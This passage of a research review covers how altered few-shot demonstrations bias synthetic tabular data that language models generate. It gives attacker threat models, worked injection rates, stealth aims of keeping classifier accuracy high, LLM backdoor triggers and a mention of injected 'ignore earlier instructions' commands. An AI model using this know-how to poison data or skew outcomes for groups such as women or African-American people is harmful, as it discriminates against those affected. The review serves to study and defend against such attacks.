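# Manipulating few-shot examples to bias synthetic data generated by language models

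## How language models generate synthetic data from a few examples

Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate real ones. Hospitals, banks and researchers use them when real records are few, costly to collect or too private to share. They often use the data to train a classifier, a program that predicts a label such as "has diabetes" from the other facts in a record. One cheap way to produce such data is to put a few dozen real records into the prompt (the input text) of a large language model and ask for more like them.

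Each real record in the prompt is called a demonstration, and the number of demonstrations in one prompt is the context size, k. The language model that writes the new records is the generator. The new records tend to follow the demonstrations, so anyone who can alter the demonstrations can bias the output. Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) showed this in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, the single study that provides most of the direct evidence on this kind of manipulation.

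Language models generate synthetic data from a few examples through in-context learning, in which the operator writes worked examples into the prompt and the model continues the pattern. This does not change the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, called a prompt "zero-shot" if it had an instruction and no demonstrations, "one-shot" if it had a single demonstration, and "few-shot" if it had as many as fit, typically 10 to 100 at the time. A textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), describes in-context learning as a way to activate knowledge that the model already has from pretraining, its first long round of training on general text. A generated row therefore draws on both the few records in the prompt and whatever the model absorbed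 in pretraining about, say, education and income.

### From 80 records to a trained classifier

In their main experiment, Recasens and colleagues start with 80 real records. They write each one as a JSON object, a plain-text list of names and values such as {"age": 38, "education": "HS-grad", "hours-per-week": 40, "income": ">50K"}. Other experiments vary the number of records from 20 to 100.

The researchers first tell the model to act as a data generator whose samples "mirror the causal structure and feature-label distributions of the provided examples". They then ask for exactly two realistic samples, present the demonstrations, and require a JSON answer with fixed keys in a fixed order, so that a script can read it. At two rows per call, a dataset of 5,000 rows takes 2,500 calls. The researchers redraw and reshuffle the demonstrations after every ten calls, so each dataset uses about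 250 prompts, with about 20 rows generated from each. In some experiments they instead ask for one row from each of several subgroups, which fixes the subgroup sizes but lets the labels vary.

Finally, the researchers train classifiers on the generated rows and test them on real records. They use three standard types (random forest, logistic regression and gradient boosting) and TabPFN, a pretrained neural network for tables.

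The real records come from five public datasets. The last column below gives the target group, the people whose records the manipulation is meant to change.

| Dataset | Records | Positive label | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | US census data | Income above $50,000 | Married women from the United States |
| Compas | Criminal-justice records | Reoffends within two years | African-American people |
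| Diabetes | Diagnostic measurements, all numerical | Diabetes diagnosis | Ages 21 to 30 |
| Thyroid | Symptoms, risk factors, age and gender | High risk (one of three classes) | Ages 20 to 35 |
| Bank Marketing | About 42,000 bank customers | Subscribes to a term deposit | Under 30 |

The grouping varies for the Adult dataset, where some experiments target all women or combinations of gender and race. The "positive" label is simply the label under study, and in Compas, Diabetes and Thyroid it is an unfavorable outcome for the person.

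The generators are Granite-8B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen-70B, openly available models of roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters. All are small or old compared with the models of late 2026, and the choice of model matters for this task, so the exact figures from Recasens and colleagues may not hold for current models. *TabGen-ICL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared generators on a table of California house prices. GPT-4o reproduced the distributions of single columns better than the smaller GPT-4o-mini (94.7 against 91.9 on a 100-point scale), and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better than Gemini 1.5 Flash, but Claude 3 Sonnet did no better than the smaller Claude 3 Haiku.

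The test datasets are a second reason for caution. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) points out that tests of synthetic tables often rely on small, canonical datasets, which a language model may have seen in its pretraining data. A model that has memorised part of the Adult dataset is drawing on more than the 80 records in its prompt.

### Why prompt at all?

Conventional generators for tables, such as GANs, variational autoencoders and diffusion models, are neural networks trained from scratch on only the table they imitate, so 50 rows give them very little to learn from. A language model already has general knowledge, and the operator can use it without special hardware or a training run.

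Seedat, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Curated LLM*, measured the benefit of synthetic data on Brazilian Covid-19 records. They scored classifiers by AUC, the percentage chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; random guessing scores 50. Classifiers trained on 20 real patients scored 68.5, compared with 73.8 for those trained on rows GPT-4 generated from the same patients and 61.7 for those trained on rows from TVAE, a variational autoencoder. The groups with the fewest records gained most. Accuracy rose by 8.7 percentage points for the ethnic category Amarela, which had at most one record among the 20. When the prompt omitted the feature names and the description of the dataset, far fewer of the generated rows resembled real patients.

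In the same experiments, GPT-4 did badly on the Adult dataset. Classifiers trained on its rows scored an AUC of 50.4, while those trained on the 20 real records alone scored 77.5. Recasens and colleagues got better results on that dataset. With 80 examples and no manipulation, their four language models produced Adult data on which a random forest scored between 0.64 and 0.74 in macro F1 (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1), compared with 0.45 to 0.57 for four conventional generators. But on Compas and Thyroid, the best conventional generator did about as well as the best language model. Prompting is convenient and often, though not always, works better when there is very little data.

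With plenty of data, the ranking reverses. In tests by Fang and colleagues, the diffusion model TabSyn, trained on full tables of 11,000 to 27,000 rows, had an average error of 1.4% on single-column distributions, compared with 9.1% for their own method of prompting GPT-4o.

### Fine-tuning, curation and selection

Another option is to fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on the target table and so changing its parameters. The best-known example is GReaT, which Borisov and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Language Models are Realistic Tabular Data Generators*. GReaT turns each row into a sentence ("age is 38, education is HS-grad") and shuffles the order of the features, so that the model learns to complete a row from any starting point. It then fine-tunes GPT-2 or a compressed version of it on these sentences. To generate a new row, the operator supplies a feature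 name, with or without a value, and the model completes the row. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) rates the resulting data as more useful than that of most alternatives but notes that sampling is slow.

Fine-tuning also needs more rows than many users have. GReaT's data from the 20 Covid patients gave an AUC of 57.4. It came close to GPT-4 in the overall ranking only at around 200 rows, and with poor rows filtered out. A fine-tuned generator's parameters also retain the influence of its training rows, whereas a prompted generator loses the influence of old demonstrations when the user replaces them.

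Three methods keep the model fixed and improve the prompt or the output. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) classes all three as prompt-based.

CLLM, the method of Seedat and colleagues, adds a curation step. The operator trains a classifier on the small real dataset and saves it at several stages of training. For each generated row, the operator then averages two values over those stages: the probability p that the classifier gives to the row's label, and the uncertainty p(1 − p). The operator discards rows with low averages on both, because the classifier confidently and consistently predicts a different label for them. On Adult with 20 real records, curation raised the AUC for GPT-4's data from 50.4 to 71.5, which was still below the AUC for the real records alone. Recasens and colleagues used CLLM's prompt structure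 but not its curation.

*EPIC* (Kim, Kim and Choo, 2024) addresses rare classes. If 5% of patients have a disease, a random draw of demonstrations contains almost none of them, and the model represents them poorly. EPIC therefore uses equal numbers of demonstrations from each class, grouped by class and written as comma-separated rows, which are shorter than full sentences. Where many columns share the same values, such as true and false, EPIC replaces them with codes unique to each column. The prompt ends with a bare header line instead of an instruction, and the model continues the pattern with a new set of rows. The operator discards rows with category values that the original data lack, then draws new demonstrations for the next round. In their experiments, balanced demonstrations substantially improved the generated data for rare classes. The operator deliberately controls the output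 through the mix of labels in the prompt, and someone who wanted to bias the data could do the same.

TabGen-ICL, a method by Fang and colleagues, chooses demonstrations from the parts of the real data that the generated data still underrepresents. It starts with a random set of real records and generates a first batch. It then picks a column at random, groups the real records by their value in that column, and finds the group that would bring the generated data closest to the real distribution if added to it. The next demonstrations come from that group, and the cycle repeats. With GPT-4o-mini, this reduced the shortfall in coverage of the real data by 42% compared with random selection. However, the method needs a large pool of records to choose from. When the whole dataset fits into one prompt, as is roughly the case with 80 records, TabGen-ICL becomes random sampling.

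### Measuring the generated data

Judging the generated data requires measuring both how closely they resemble real data and how fair they are to different groups. To measure fairness, an auditor divides people into groups by a characteristic such as race, sex or age, called the protected attribute. In the formulas below, T is the target group and O is everyone else.

- The label rate is the share of records, overall or in one group, that carry the positive label.
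- Statistical parity difference (SPD) is the gap between two groups' label rates: SPD = rate(T) − rate(O). Zero means equal rates.
- Equal opportunity compares true positive rates (TPR), the share of truly positive people whom the classifier labels positive: |TPR(T) − TPR(O)|.
- Equalized odds also takes in false positive rates (FPR), the share of truly negative people whom the classifier labels positive: ½ (|TPR(T) − TPR(O)| + |FPR(T) − FPR(O)|).
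- Macro F1 measures a classifier's usefulness. For each class, F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of predictions of that class that are right and recall is the share of its true members that the classifier finds. The macro version averages over classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.
- Total variation distance (TVD) compares a categorical column in real data R and generated data G: ½ Σ |R(v) − G(v)|, summed over the categories v. Recasens and colleagues print 1 − TVD, so higher is better in their tables.
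- Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) does the same job for numerical columns: ½ KL(R‖M) + ½ KL(G‖M), where M is the average of the two distributions and KL(R‖M) is the mean of log(R/M) over R. Zero means identical.
- Association matrix distance is the average gap between real and generated data in how strongly each pair of columns is related.
- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records at once, using a function that scores the similarity of any two. It is near zero when the datasets match.

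Recasens and colleagues abbreviate equal opportunity as EO and equalized odds as EOD, whereas Zhang and colleagues use EO for equalized odds.

Synthetic disparity is the SPD of the generated rows, and downstream disparity is the SPD of the predictions that a classifier trained on those rows makes about real people. The error margins for synthetic disparity come from splitting one generated dataset into five blocks, not from repeating the whole generation.

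Suppose a prompt holds 80 records from the Adult dataset, 40 of women and 40 of men, and 10 of the women and 20 of the men have high incomes. With women as the target group, SPD is the women's high-income rate minus the men's, or 0.25 − 0.50 = −0.25. An attacker then fills 24 of the 80 places with high-income women. The injection rate π, the share of demonstrations altered or planted, is 24/80 = 0.3. If the other 56 records keep the old proportions, they contain 28 women, 7 of them with high incomes, and 28 men, 14 of them with high incomes. The prompt now has 52 women, 31 with high incomes, a rate of about 0.60. The men's rate is still 0.50, so SPD has risen to about +0.10.

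The study gives the formula above, but the values in its tables have the opposite sign because they subtract the target group's rate from everyone else's. In the Diabetes results, the formula should give a negative SPD for a classifier trained on real data, since young adults have diabetes less often than older people, but the table prints +0.29. Under the tables' convention, the example runs from +0.25 to −0.10, and planted positive labels lower SPD. This report quotes the study's figures with their printed signs.

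The tables also put a downward arrow beside SPD, which usually means "lower is better". But the fair value is zero, so a printed SPD of −0.85 is an extreme disparity. Some of the study's charts plot the absolute value, which avoids the sign problem but can hide an attack. In the example, the absolute gap shrinks from 0.25 to 0.10, which looks like an improvement, even though the women's label rate has more than doubled. It is safer to compare the signed SPD with its value for the same generator with clean demonstrations.

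## Who can alter the examples, and to what end

In the Adult example, an attacker filled 24 of the 80 example slots in a prompt with high-income women. Whether anyone could do this to a real pipeline depends on where its demonstrations come from and who has access to them. A threat model is a short written description of one particular attacker and their access to them, which the operator uses to decide what to test for.

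Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classify attacks on AI systems by five things. A threat model can use the same five:

- the type of system: here, a language model that generates records, and usually a classifier that learns from them
- the stage at which the attack happens: here, when the operator assembles the prompt, long after the generator's own training
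- the attacker's access, meaning what they can change
- the attacker's knowledge
- the attacker's goal

Access, knowledge and goal differ from one pipeline to the next.

### Three ways in

| Way in | What the attacker controls | What the attacker cannot see or do |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing records to a shared prompt | A share π of the demonstrations | See the other contributors' records or the model's parameters |
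| Writing to a database that supplies the demonstrations | Some of the records in the database | See which records a given prompt will contain, or how many |
| Choosing among genuine records | Which records enter the prompt | Invent a record, or change a value or label |

In Recasens and colleagues' threat model, several users each send a few records to one language-model service for a shared prompt, and one user is malicious. An injection rate of 0.3 would be a large share for one contributor among twenty, but close to an equal share if three or four hospitals pool their records.

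When examples come from a database, the share of planted records in the prompt can differ greatly from the share in the database. Suppose that 24 of 1,000 records are false. A random draw of 80 contains about two of them. But if the operator retrieves the 80 records most similar to a description such as "young women with diabetes", and the attacker has written all 24 to match it, all 24 enter the prompt and the injection rate is 0.3. Recasens and colleagues mention that an attacker could exploit weaknesses in the retrieval step, but their experiments do not include retrieval. At π = 0.3, every prompt contains exactly 24 manipulated records, so their results describe an attacker who can insert the same share of records into every prompt.

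If the pool contains enough high-income women, an attacker who can only choose among genuine records can select 24 of them and give the prompt the same label rates as inventing 24 would. Every record would still pass a check against its source. The attacker must be able to see the pool, and the pool must contain more records than the prompt uses, so this attack is impossible when the operator has only 80 records and uses them all.

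### Knowledge and aims

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) grades attackers by what they know about the victim's model and training data. A white-box attacker knows everything, a grey-box attacker knows part of it, and a black-box attacker can only send queries and observe the answers. For an attacker who writes demonstrations, the model's internals matter little, but knowledge of the records matters more. Recasens and colleagues test three levels of that knowledge in their experiments.

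An attacker who knows only the protected attribute can change how many records of each group the prompt contains. One who also knows the label can associate a group with an outcome. Neither needs to know typical values for the other columns, because a language model will supply them if asked for records without any examples. An attacker who does know the typical values can write feature-aligned examples, which combine the target group and the chosen label with plausible values for everything else. Recasens and colleagues call this the worst case and leave partly informed attackers to future work. Still, many people who handle such records at work would know enough to write these examples.

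Recasens and colleagues describe the attacker in their experiments at the two lower levels as weaker, which is true of the attacker's knowledge but not of their access. In those experiments, the researchers set the make-up of the whole prompt, including the label rate of the group they were not targeting. A contributor who supplied only 24 of the 80 examples could not do that.

The attacker's aim determines what the operator should measure.

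- An overall shift changes the distribution of one variable across the whole dataset, such as the share of women.
- A changed label rate in one group might give young adults more diabetes diagnoses while everyone else's rate stays put.
- A changed feature profile alters what the members of a group look like. If every young diabetic in the generated data is overweight, a classifier may learn to miss the slim ones, even though the group's label rate is correct.

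The attacker in the main experiments wants to change one group's label rate while keeping the classifier's overall accuracy high, so that nobody investigates. The planted records also carry chosen feature values, so the attack changes labels and profiles together, and the results cannot show how well changing profiles alone would work. The attacker always plants positive labels, though a real attacker might want to lower a group's rate.

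A complete threat model can be quite short. For a group of hospitals, it might read as follows:

*Four hospitals each contribute 20 diabetes records to one prompt. An employee at one hospital can write all 20 of its records, so π is at most 0.25. This person cannot see the other 60 records or the generator's parameters, but knows the columns, the label and the usual range of values. The aim is to raise the diabetes rate among patients aged 21 to 30 without reducing the classifier's accuracy.*

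The operator can run that test directly, with 20 planted records among 80.

### Poisoning, triggers and injected instructions

Data poisoning usually means slipping false records into a model's training set. In *PoisonForge* (2026), the attacker adds about 1% of false pairs to a language model's instruction-tuning data, which is just ten pairs in one setting, but has no access to the system prompts that operators later use. By contrast, someone who alters demonstrations can reach only the prompt. Replacing the altered demonstrations ends that attack, but it would not necessarily remove a bias in the generator itself. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) reports that an attacker can plant such a bias with as few as 25 training samples.

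For the classifier at the end of the pipeline, however, altered demonstrations amount to poisoned training data, with the generator as a middle step. The aims also resemble those of known poisoning attacks. Zhao and colleagues describe some that widen the gaps between demographic groups, and others that harm one subpopulation while preserving accuracy for everyone else.

A backdoor is a form of poisoning that depends on a hidden trigger. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), the attacker's planted examples, which contain a special phrase and a false label, make up 3% of the training data. The model should then give the attacker's label whenever the phrase appears and behave normally otherwise. Recasens and colleagues study an attack on demonstrations that needs no trigger. Any skew appears in the ordinary output, so an operator with a good basis for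 comparison can find it without guessing a secret phrase.

Prompt injection uses text that a model treats as a command, such as a line in a record's comment field telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. It is called "indirect" when the command is inside data that the model reads, and Vassilev and colleagues list this form separately from data poisoning. Altered demonstrations share features with both. They enter through the prompt, and Recasens and colleagues present their attack as a new perspective on prompt injection. But the demonstrations contain only well-formed records, so a filter that looks for suspicious instructions would find none.

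### ICLPoison: an attack on accuracy

ICLPoison, an early attack on few-shot examples, had a purpose other than biasing synthetic data. In *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied language models that classify short texts, such as sentences from film reviews, after reading five labelled examples. Their attacker can edit part of the pool of examples but does not know which model the victim uses, how many examples go into a prompt or how the prompt presents them.

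ICLPoison changes up to five words, characters or tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) in each example and leaves the labels unchanged. To choose the edits, the attacker runs an openly available model and searches, one edit at a time, for those that most change its hidden states, the internal values that each layer computes.

When the attacker swapped synonyms into every example, Llama2-7B's accuracy on film reviews fell from 88.6% to 18.5%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Giving the examples random labels instead reduced it only to 82.1%. The synonym swaps lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 95.1% to 81.5%, even though the attacker had designed them on Llama2-7B. Editing 10% of the pool lowered Llama2-7B's accuracy by more than 7 percentage points, although about 59% of random five-example prompts would contain no edited example.

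These models are old now. He and colleagues also counted wrong answers, a measure that does not carry over to generation because a generated row has no right answer to compare it with. A record of a married woman with a high income is plausible, but a skewed dataset has too many of them, and checking the rows one at a time would not reveal the excess.

### Two experiments on table classifiers

Two studies from November 2026 attack TabPFN and a similar model, TabICL. These tabular foundation models classify a row of a table by comparing it with labelled rows in their context, without training on the task.

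*Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) assumes an attacker who wants to change the prediction for one particular row, perhaps their own loan application. The attacker knows that row's values and can write to the table that supplies the context. They overwrite one to five random context rows with exact copies of the target row's values, each with the wrong label.

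Across 30 datasets, with contexts of up to 2,400 rows, a single mislabelled copy flipped an average of 53% of TabICL's previously correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's. The effect of one copy varied by dataset, from flipping no predictions to flipping all of them. Three copies flipped an average of 94% and 97%. Copies with the true label flipped only one prediction in the entire study, so the wrong label caused the flips. Performance on other rows hardly changed, with AUC shifting by no more than 0.1 points on average.

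The way these models use their context helps explain why so few rows are enough. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, found that TabPFN behaves much like a weighted vote among the context rows, while TabICL behaves as if it assigns a row to the class with the nearest average. Their attacks targeted overall accuracy, for example by flipping the labels of the rows with the most weight. Alparslan measured the vote for one chosen row. An exact copy resembles that row as closely as any row can. Where a single copy flipped TabPFN's prediction, it held 31% of the weight on average and raised the share held by genuine rows of the wrong class from 11% to 45%.

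An attacker targeting a generator wants to change a rate across thousands of new records, not the result for one target row, so making a false record closely resemble one of them doesn't help. One false record in 80 is 1.25% of the prompt and will barely change a label rate if the generator roughly follows the overall make-up of its demonstrations. Alparslan's figures therefore do not show that a single record can skew a synthetic dataset.

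More reassuringly, the second study, *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026), found no systematic loss of accuracy when the attacker could only select genuine, correctly labelled rows. The tests used two datasets of network traffic, with 2,000 context rows per run, half benign and half malicious. The attacker filled up to 20% of the context with the rows closest to the opposite class, taking the same number from each class. On one dataset, TabPFN's accuracy fell from 99.76% to 99.60% and TabICL's from 99.78% to 99.70%. Accuracy did not decline steadily even on the test rows nearest the boundary between the classes.

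Other attackers in the same study did more damage. When the attacker relabelled malicious rows as benign, at a poison rate of 20%, TabICL's accuracy fell to about 88%, though TabPFN stayed near 99%. A hidden trigger worked far better, which shows that a backdoor can enter through the context as well as through training. The attacker set a few features to an extreme value in ten context rows and labelled those rows benign. When malicious rows had the same extreme values, the models classified at least 95% of them as benign.

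Nassiri and colleagues' result on selection is weak evidence about generation, because the attacker had to keep the classes balanced. Someone who wants to skew synthetic data would pick records that upset the balance of groups and labels. They also measured accuracy, on tasks where the models started above 99%, and did not look at the distribution of any output. They warn against generalising and note that class-imbalanced selection may behave differently.

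### How new is the threat?

Recasens and colleagues call biased demonstrations a new attack surface. Alparslan sees less novelty in a related attack on table classifiers, because models trained on the same poisoned rows were also vulnerable. One mislabelled copy of a row flipped 98.7% of a random forest's correct predictions and 52% of those of CatBoost, a gradient-boosting model, but only 1.8% of a logistic regression's. Alparslan considers only the timing new, because in the related attack the false row takes effect at prediction time, without a training run, and the attacker can delete it afterwards.

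Timing matters in generation too, and when an attacker can act depends on how the operator stores the demonstrations. If every prompt uses the same checked file of 80 records, the attacker has to alter the file before the operator finalizes it. If the pipeline draws on a database that people are still editing, a planted record can affect the next call and be removed the same day. The skewed rows remain, but without a log of the prompts the operator may never learn what caused the skew. Restricting who can write to the source, one of Alparslan's recommendations, helps in both cases.

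Altering the examples in a prompt also gives an attacker more influence than adding false records directly to the finished dataset. If someone added 24 false records to a training set of 5,000, they would make up about 0.5% of it. In a prompt of 80 records, the same 24 are 30% of the evidence from which the generator writes all 5,000 rows. But this influence comes from having so few real records, and a conventional generator trained on the same 80 might be just as easy to skew. The evidence so far shows that the source of the demonstrations needs guarding. It doesn't show that prompting is more fragile than training a generator on the same records, because Recasens and colleagues ran their four conventional generators only on clean data. They suggest that future work compare prompting with fine-tuning on similarly poisoned records.

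## Why generated data takes on the statistics of the examples

The most common explanation for why generated rows follow the demonstrations is Bayesian. Bayesian inference combines a prior, the belief held before seeing any evidence, with the evidence to give an updated belief, the posterior. For a language model, pretraining supplies the prior, such as a rough estimate of how many people earn more than $50,000, and the demonstrations are the evidence.

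Suppose that a generator's prior is worth 20 records, 2 of them with the positive label, a rate of 10%. The operator adds 20 demonstrations, half of them positive. Together that makes 12 positive records out of 40, so the expected label rate in the output is 30%. With 80 demonstrations, again half of them positive, it is 42 out of 100, or 42%. In general, if the prior is worth n records,

expected rate = (n × prior rate + k × demonstration rate) / (n + k)

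For a given k, the output rate rises linearly with the demonstration rate. Each percentage point added to the demonstration rate adds k/(n + k) of a point to the output rate, which is 0.5 with 20 demonstrations and 0.8 with 80. If an attacker replaces 24 of the 80 records with positive ones and the other 56 stay half positive, the demonstration rate rises from 50% to 65% and the expected output rate from 42% to 54%. Adding demonstrations makes the output match the records more closely, whether they are honest or false, and a stronger prior (a larger n) has the opposite effect.

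The numbers here are invented, and whether real models behave this way is an empirical question. The idea goes back to Xie and colleagues (2022), who showed that an ideal predictor can learn from examples by implicit Bayesian inference if its training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that generate sequences. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that this result depends on specific assumptions and is not a theorem about ordinary prompts, let alone a prompt of 80 census records in JSON.

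### The mixture formula

Recasens and colleagues express the same idea for whole distributions instead of a single rate:

G ≈ (1 − α) Z + α Φ(P)

G is the distribution of the generated data, Z is the zero-shot distribution (from the same prompt without demonstrations), and P is the distribution of the demonstrations. Φ is the change a particular model makes to P when imitating it. The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and depends on k. If Φ leaves P unchanged, the formula matches the worked example with α = 0.5 for 20 demonstrations and α = 0.8 for 80.

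The researchers call the formula a conceptual framework and do not estimate α. They instead measure the propagation slope, which rises with k in all four of their models, as the Bayesian account predicts. The formula cannot be falsified, because Φ can be any transformation, so one can set α to 1 and choose a Φ that fits whatever the model produced. The version that counts records is stricter because it predicts a straight line with a specific slope.

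Recasens and colleagues also have to separate the effect of the demonstrations' content from the effect of having demonstrations at all. A prompt with 80 records is longer than one with none and has a different format, and either difference can shift the output. They therefore generate records with no demonstrations, put k of those records back into the prompt as demonstrations, and generate again. This second output is the reference distribution, which they compare with the output they get after skewing one variable in the demonstrations.

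### Coin flips

The correct posterior for a coin of unknown bias takes one line of arithmetic, whereas nobody can calculate it for a table of census records. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) used coins to test small open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They tested most of them both as base models, which have only had pretraining, and as instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests. They gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", in 50 wordings, and recorded the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next word.

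With no other information, every model favoured heads. When the prompt stated the coin's bias ("When I flip coins, they land on heads X% of the time"), the base models mostly still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, whatever X was. The instruction-tuned models matched the stated bias somewhat better, mainly when X was 0 or 100.

Listing past flips in the prompt worked better than statements and moved the predictions towards the coin's true rate. Three flips clearly improved the predictions, but even 100 did not make them fully match that rate. Among the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the largest was mostly worse at using the examples than the smaller ones. Experiments with dice gave similar results.

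Examples outweighed an explicit statement of the bias, which suggests that an operator may not be able to correct skewed demonstrations by writing the right label rate into the prompt. However, the models were small and gave one-word answers, so fairness instructions for generating tables need to be tested separately.

Gupta and colleagues also switched coins halfway through, from one with 75% heads for the first 50 flips to one with 25% for the next 50. A standard Bayesian calculation gives every flip equal weight, so it adapts slowly to the switch. The models adapted faster, as if old flips counted for less. The researchers fitted a discount factor γ that shrinks the weight of each earlier flip every time a new one arrives.

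| Model | Best-fit γ | Flips that effectively count, 1/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.88 | 8 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.69 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 2 |
| OLMoE-7B, base | 0.33 | 1.5 |

Gupta and colleagues describe the discount as slight, but a model whose estimate effectively rests on two flips is far from the textbook calculation. If generators treated table rows the same way, a planted record near the end of the prompt would matter much more than one near the beginning, and going from 20 demonstrations to 80 would change little. Recasens and colleagues found that the output kept moving closer to the demonstrations up to 80, so such steep discounting probably does not carry over to tables. Their regular reshuffling would average out any effect of position, but any such effect would remain in a pipeline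 that always puts one contributor's records last.

### Undershooting and overshooting

*BayesBench*, a set of tests by Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), includes a similar coin experiment on seven instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers showed each model 100 flips of a coin that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. At intervals they asked it to predict the next flip and recorded the probability it assigned to heads. If every probability of heads is considered equally likely at the start, the correct Bayesian answer is (1 + heads) / (2 + flips). After 25 heads in 100 flips, that is 26/102, or about 25%.

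The predictions usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount, even though the prompts included running totals of heads and tails. Small models' predictions often stayed too close to 50%. Larger models' predictions differed more clearly between the three coins but were frequently too extreme, close to 0% or 100% when the correct probability was far from either.

How the flips were grouped also affected the error, especially for small models. Qwen 3B's average error was 26 percentage points when each flip came in its own message, 15 when they came in batches of ten, and 18 when all 100 came at once.

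If generators overshot in this way, an attacker's demonstrations with a 75% label rate would produce data with a rate well above 75%. But the prediction task may explain part of the overshooting. Someone asked to predict the next flip of a coin that has landed heads 75 times out of 100 should say "heads" every time, because that is the best guess for any single flip. A generator instead has to write many rows that together look like the examples.

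### Why stated numbers work so badly

An ideal Bayesian reasoner would treat a stated probability as stronger evidence than any handful of examples. Language models often handle such statements badly, both in the coin experiments and in other settings.

*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) tested models on sentences about someone who reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. The probability of red should be 50.2%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. Across thousands of such problems, always giving 70% to the more numerous colour came closer to the right probabilities than any of the 12 instruction-tuned models in the comparison. The order of the options and the choice of colour words also swayed the answers, and GPT-4o-mini often chose whichever colour came first. Instruction tuning made the models more likely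 to answer with one of the two colours, but it also concentrated the probability on a single colour.

*Failure to Mix* (2025) prompted models to answer "1" with a given probability p. In every model tested, the share of "1" answers jumped from one extreme to the other as p increased, instead of rising in step with p. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that models' written reasoning shows they understand the distribution well, but they then fail to sample from it, favoring numbers such as 7 and 42.

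These results rule out the idea that language models are general-purpose Bayesian reasoners, but generated tables can still follow their demonstrations. Mixtral-8x7B did worse on the marble problems than a rule that puts all the probability on the more numerous colour, yet in the experiments of Recasens and colleagues, the share of a target group in its output rose linearly with that group's share of the demonstrations.

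The results may differ because the context for each answer varies more in a table than in the marble test. In the marble test, every answer comes from the same sentence, so a model that slightly favours red can answer red every time. In a table, each label belongs to a row with its own age, education and working hours, so even a generator that always picked the likelier label for each row would produce both labels. Redrawing the demonstrations every few calls adds more variety. Neither study tested this explanation.

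Newer models can do much better when they reason before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested belief updating on a fictional protein-classification task, so that the models could not know the answers from pretraining. Without reasoning, the models generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact posterior and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. With code execution, they also closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula.

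This could help the operator or the attacker. A generator that can run code could match a stated label rate precisely, which the small models in the coin experiments could not. But if no rate is stated, it could also count the labels in a poisoned prompt and reproduce their proportions more accurately than an older model would. Applying Bayes' rule would not by itself lead the generator to doubt the records, because it would need a reason to think that some of them were false.

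### Copying

A generator might also match the statistics of its examples by copying rows and changing a few digits. Ward, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Tables Leak*, looked for such copying using 35 public datasets. They put 32, 64 or 128 real rows into a prompt, asked for the same number of new ones, and tried to work out from the new rows alone which real records had been in the prompt. They wrote each record as a string of characters and counted the single-character edits needed to turn it into the nearest generated row, taking a very low count as a sign of copying.

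For Llama 3.3 70B, this attack had an average AUC of 63, where guessing scores 50. In the 20 runs with the most copying, the AUC was 97, and the attack identified 64% of the records in the prompt with no false alarms. The prompt had asked the model to maximise diversity. GPT-4o-mini copied far less, with an average AUC of 54, and 60 in the 20 runs with the most copying. Ward and colleagues suggest that some generators act less like models that learn a distribution and more like "perturbation mechanisms", which return the training examples with minor changes.

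If a generator copies demonstrations at random and alters a few digits, its output will have the same label rate as the prompt, regardless of its prior or the number of demonstrations. The copies will also keep the values planted in every other column. Matching label rates therefore do not prove that the generator is performing Bayesian inference.

Copying alone doesn't fit the evidence, though. A pure copier would follow 20 demonstrations as closely as 80, but the generators Recasens and colleagues tested stayed closer to their zero-shot output when given fewer demonstrations. Copying also seems to weaken as the prompt grows. For Llama, the AUC fell from 67 with 32 rows to 60 with 128, although part of that fall may be an artefact, because more records have a near match by chance in a larger set of generated rows. Real generators probably do some of both, in proportions that vary by model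 and dataset.

### Do the labels matter at all?

Some research seems to contradict this. Min and colleagues (2022) found that giving demonstrations random labels barely reduces a model's accuracy as a classifier, and a study by He and colleagues found much the same with film reviews. If the labels in examples affect models so little, changing them should have little effect on the data the models generate.

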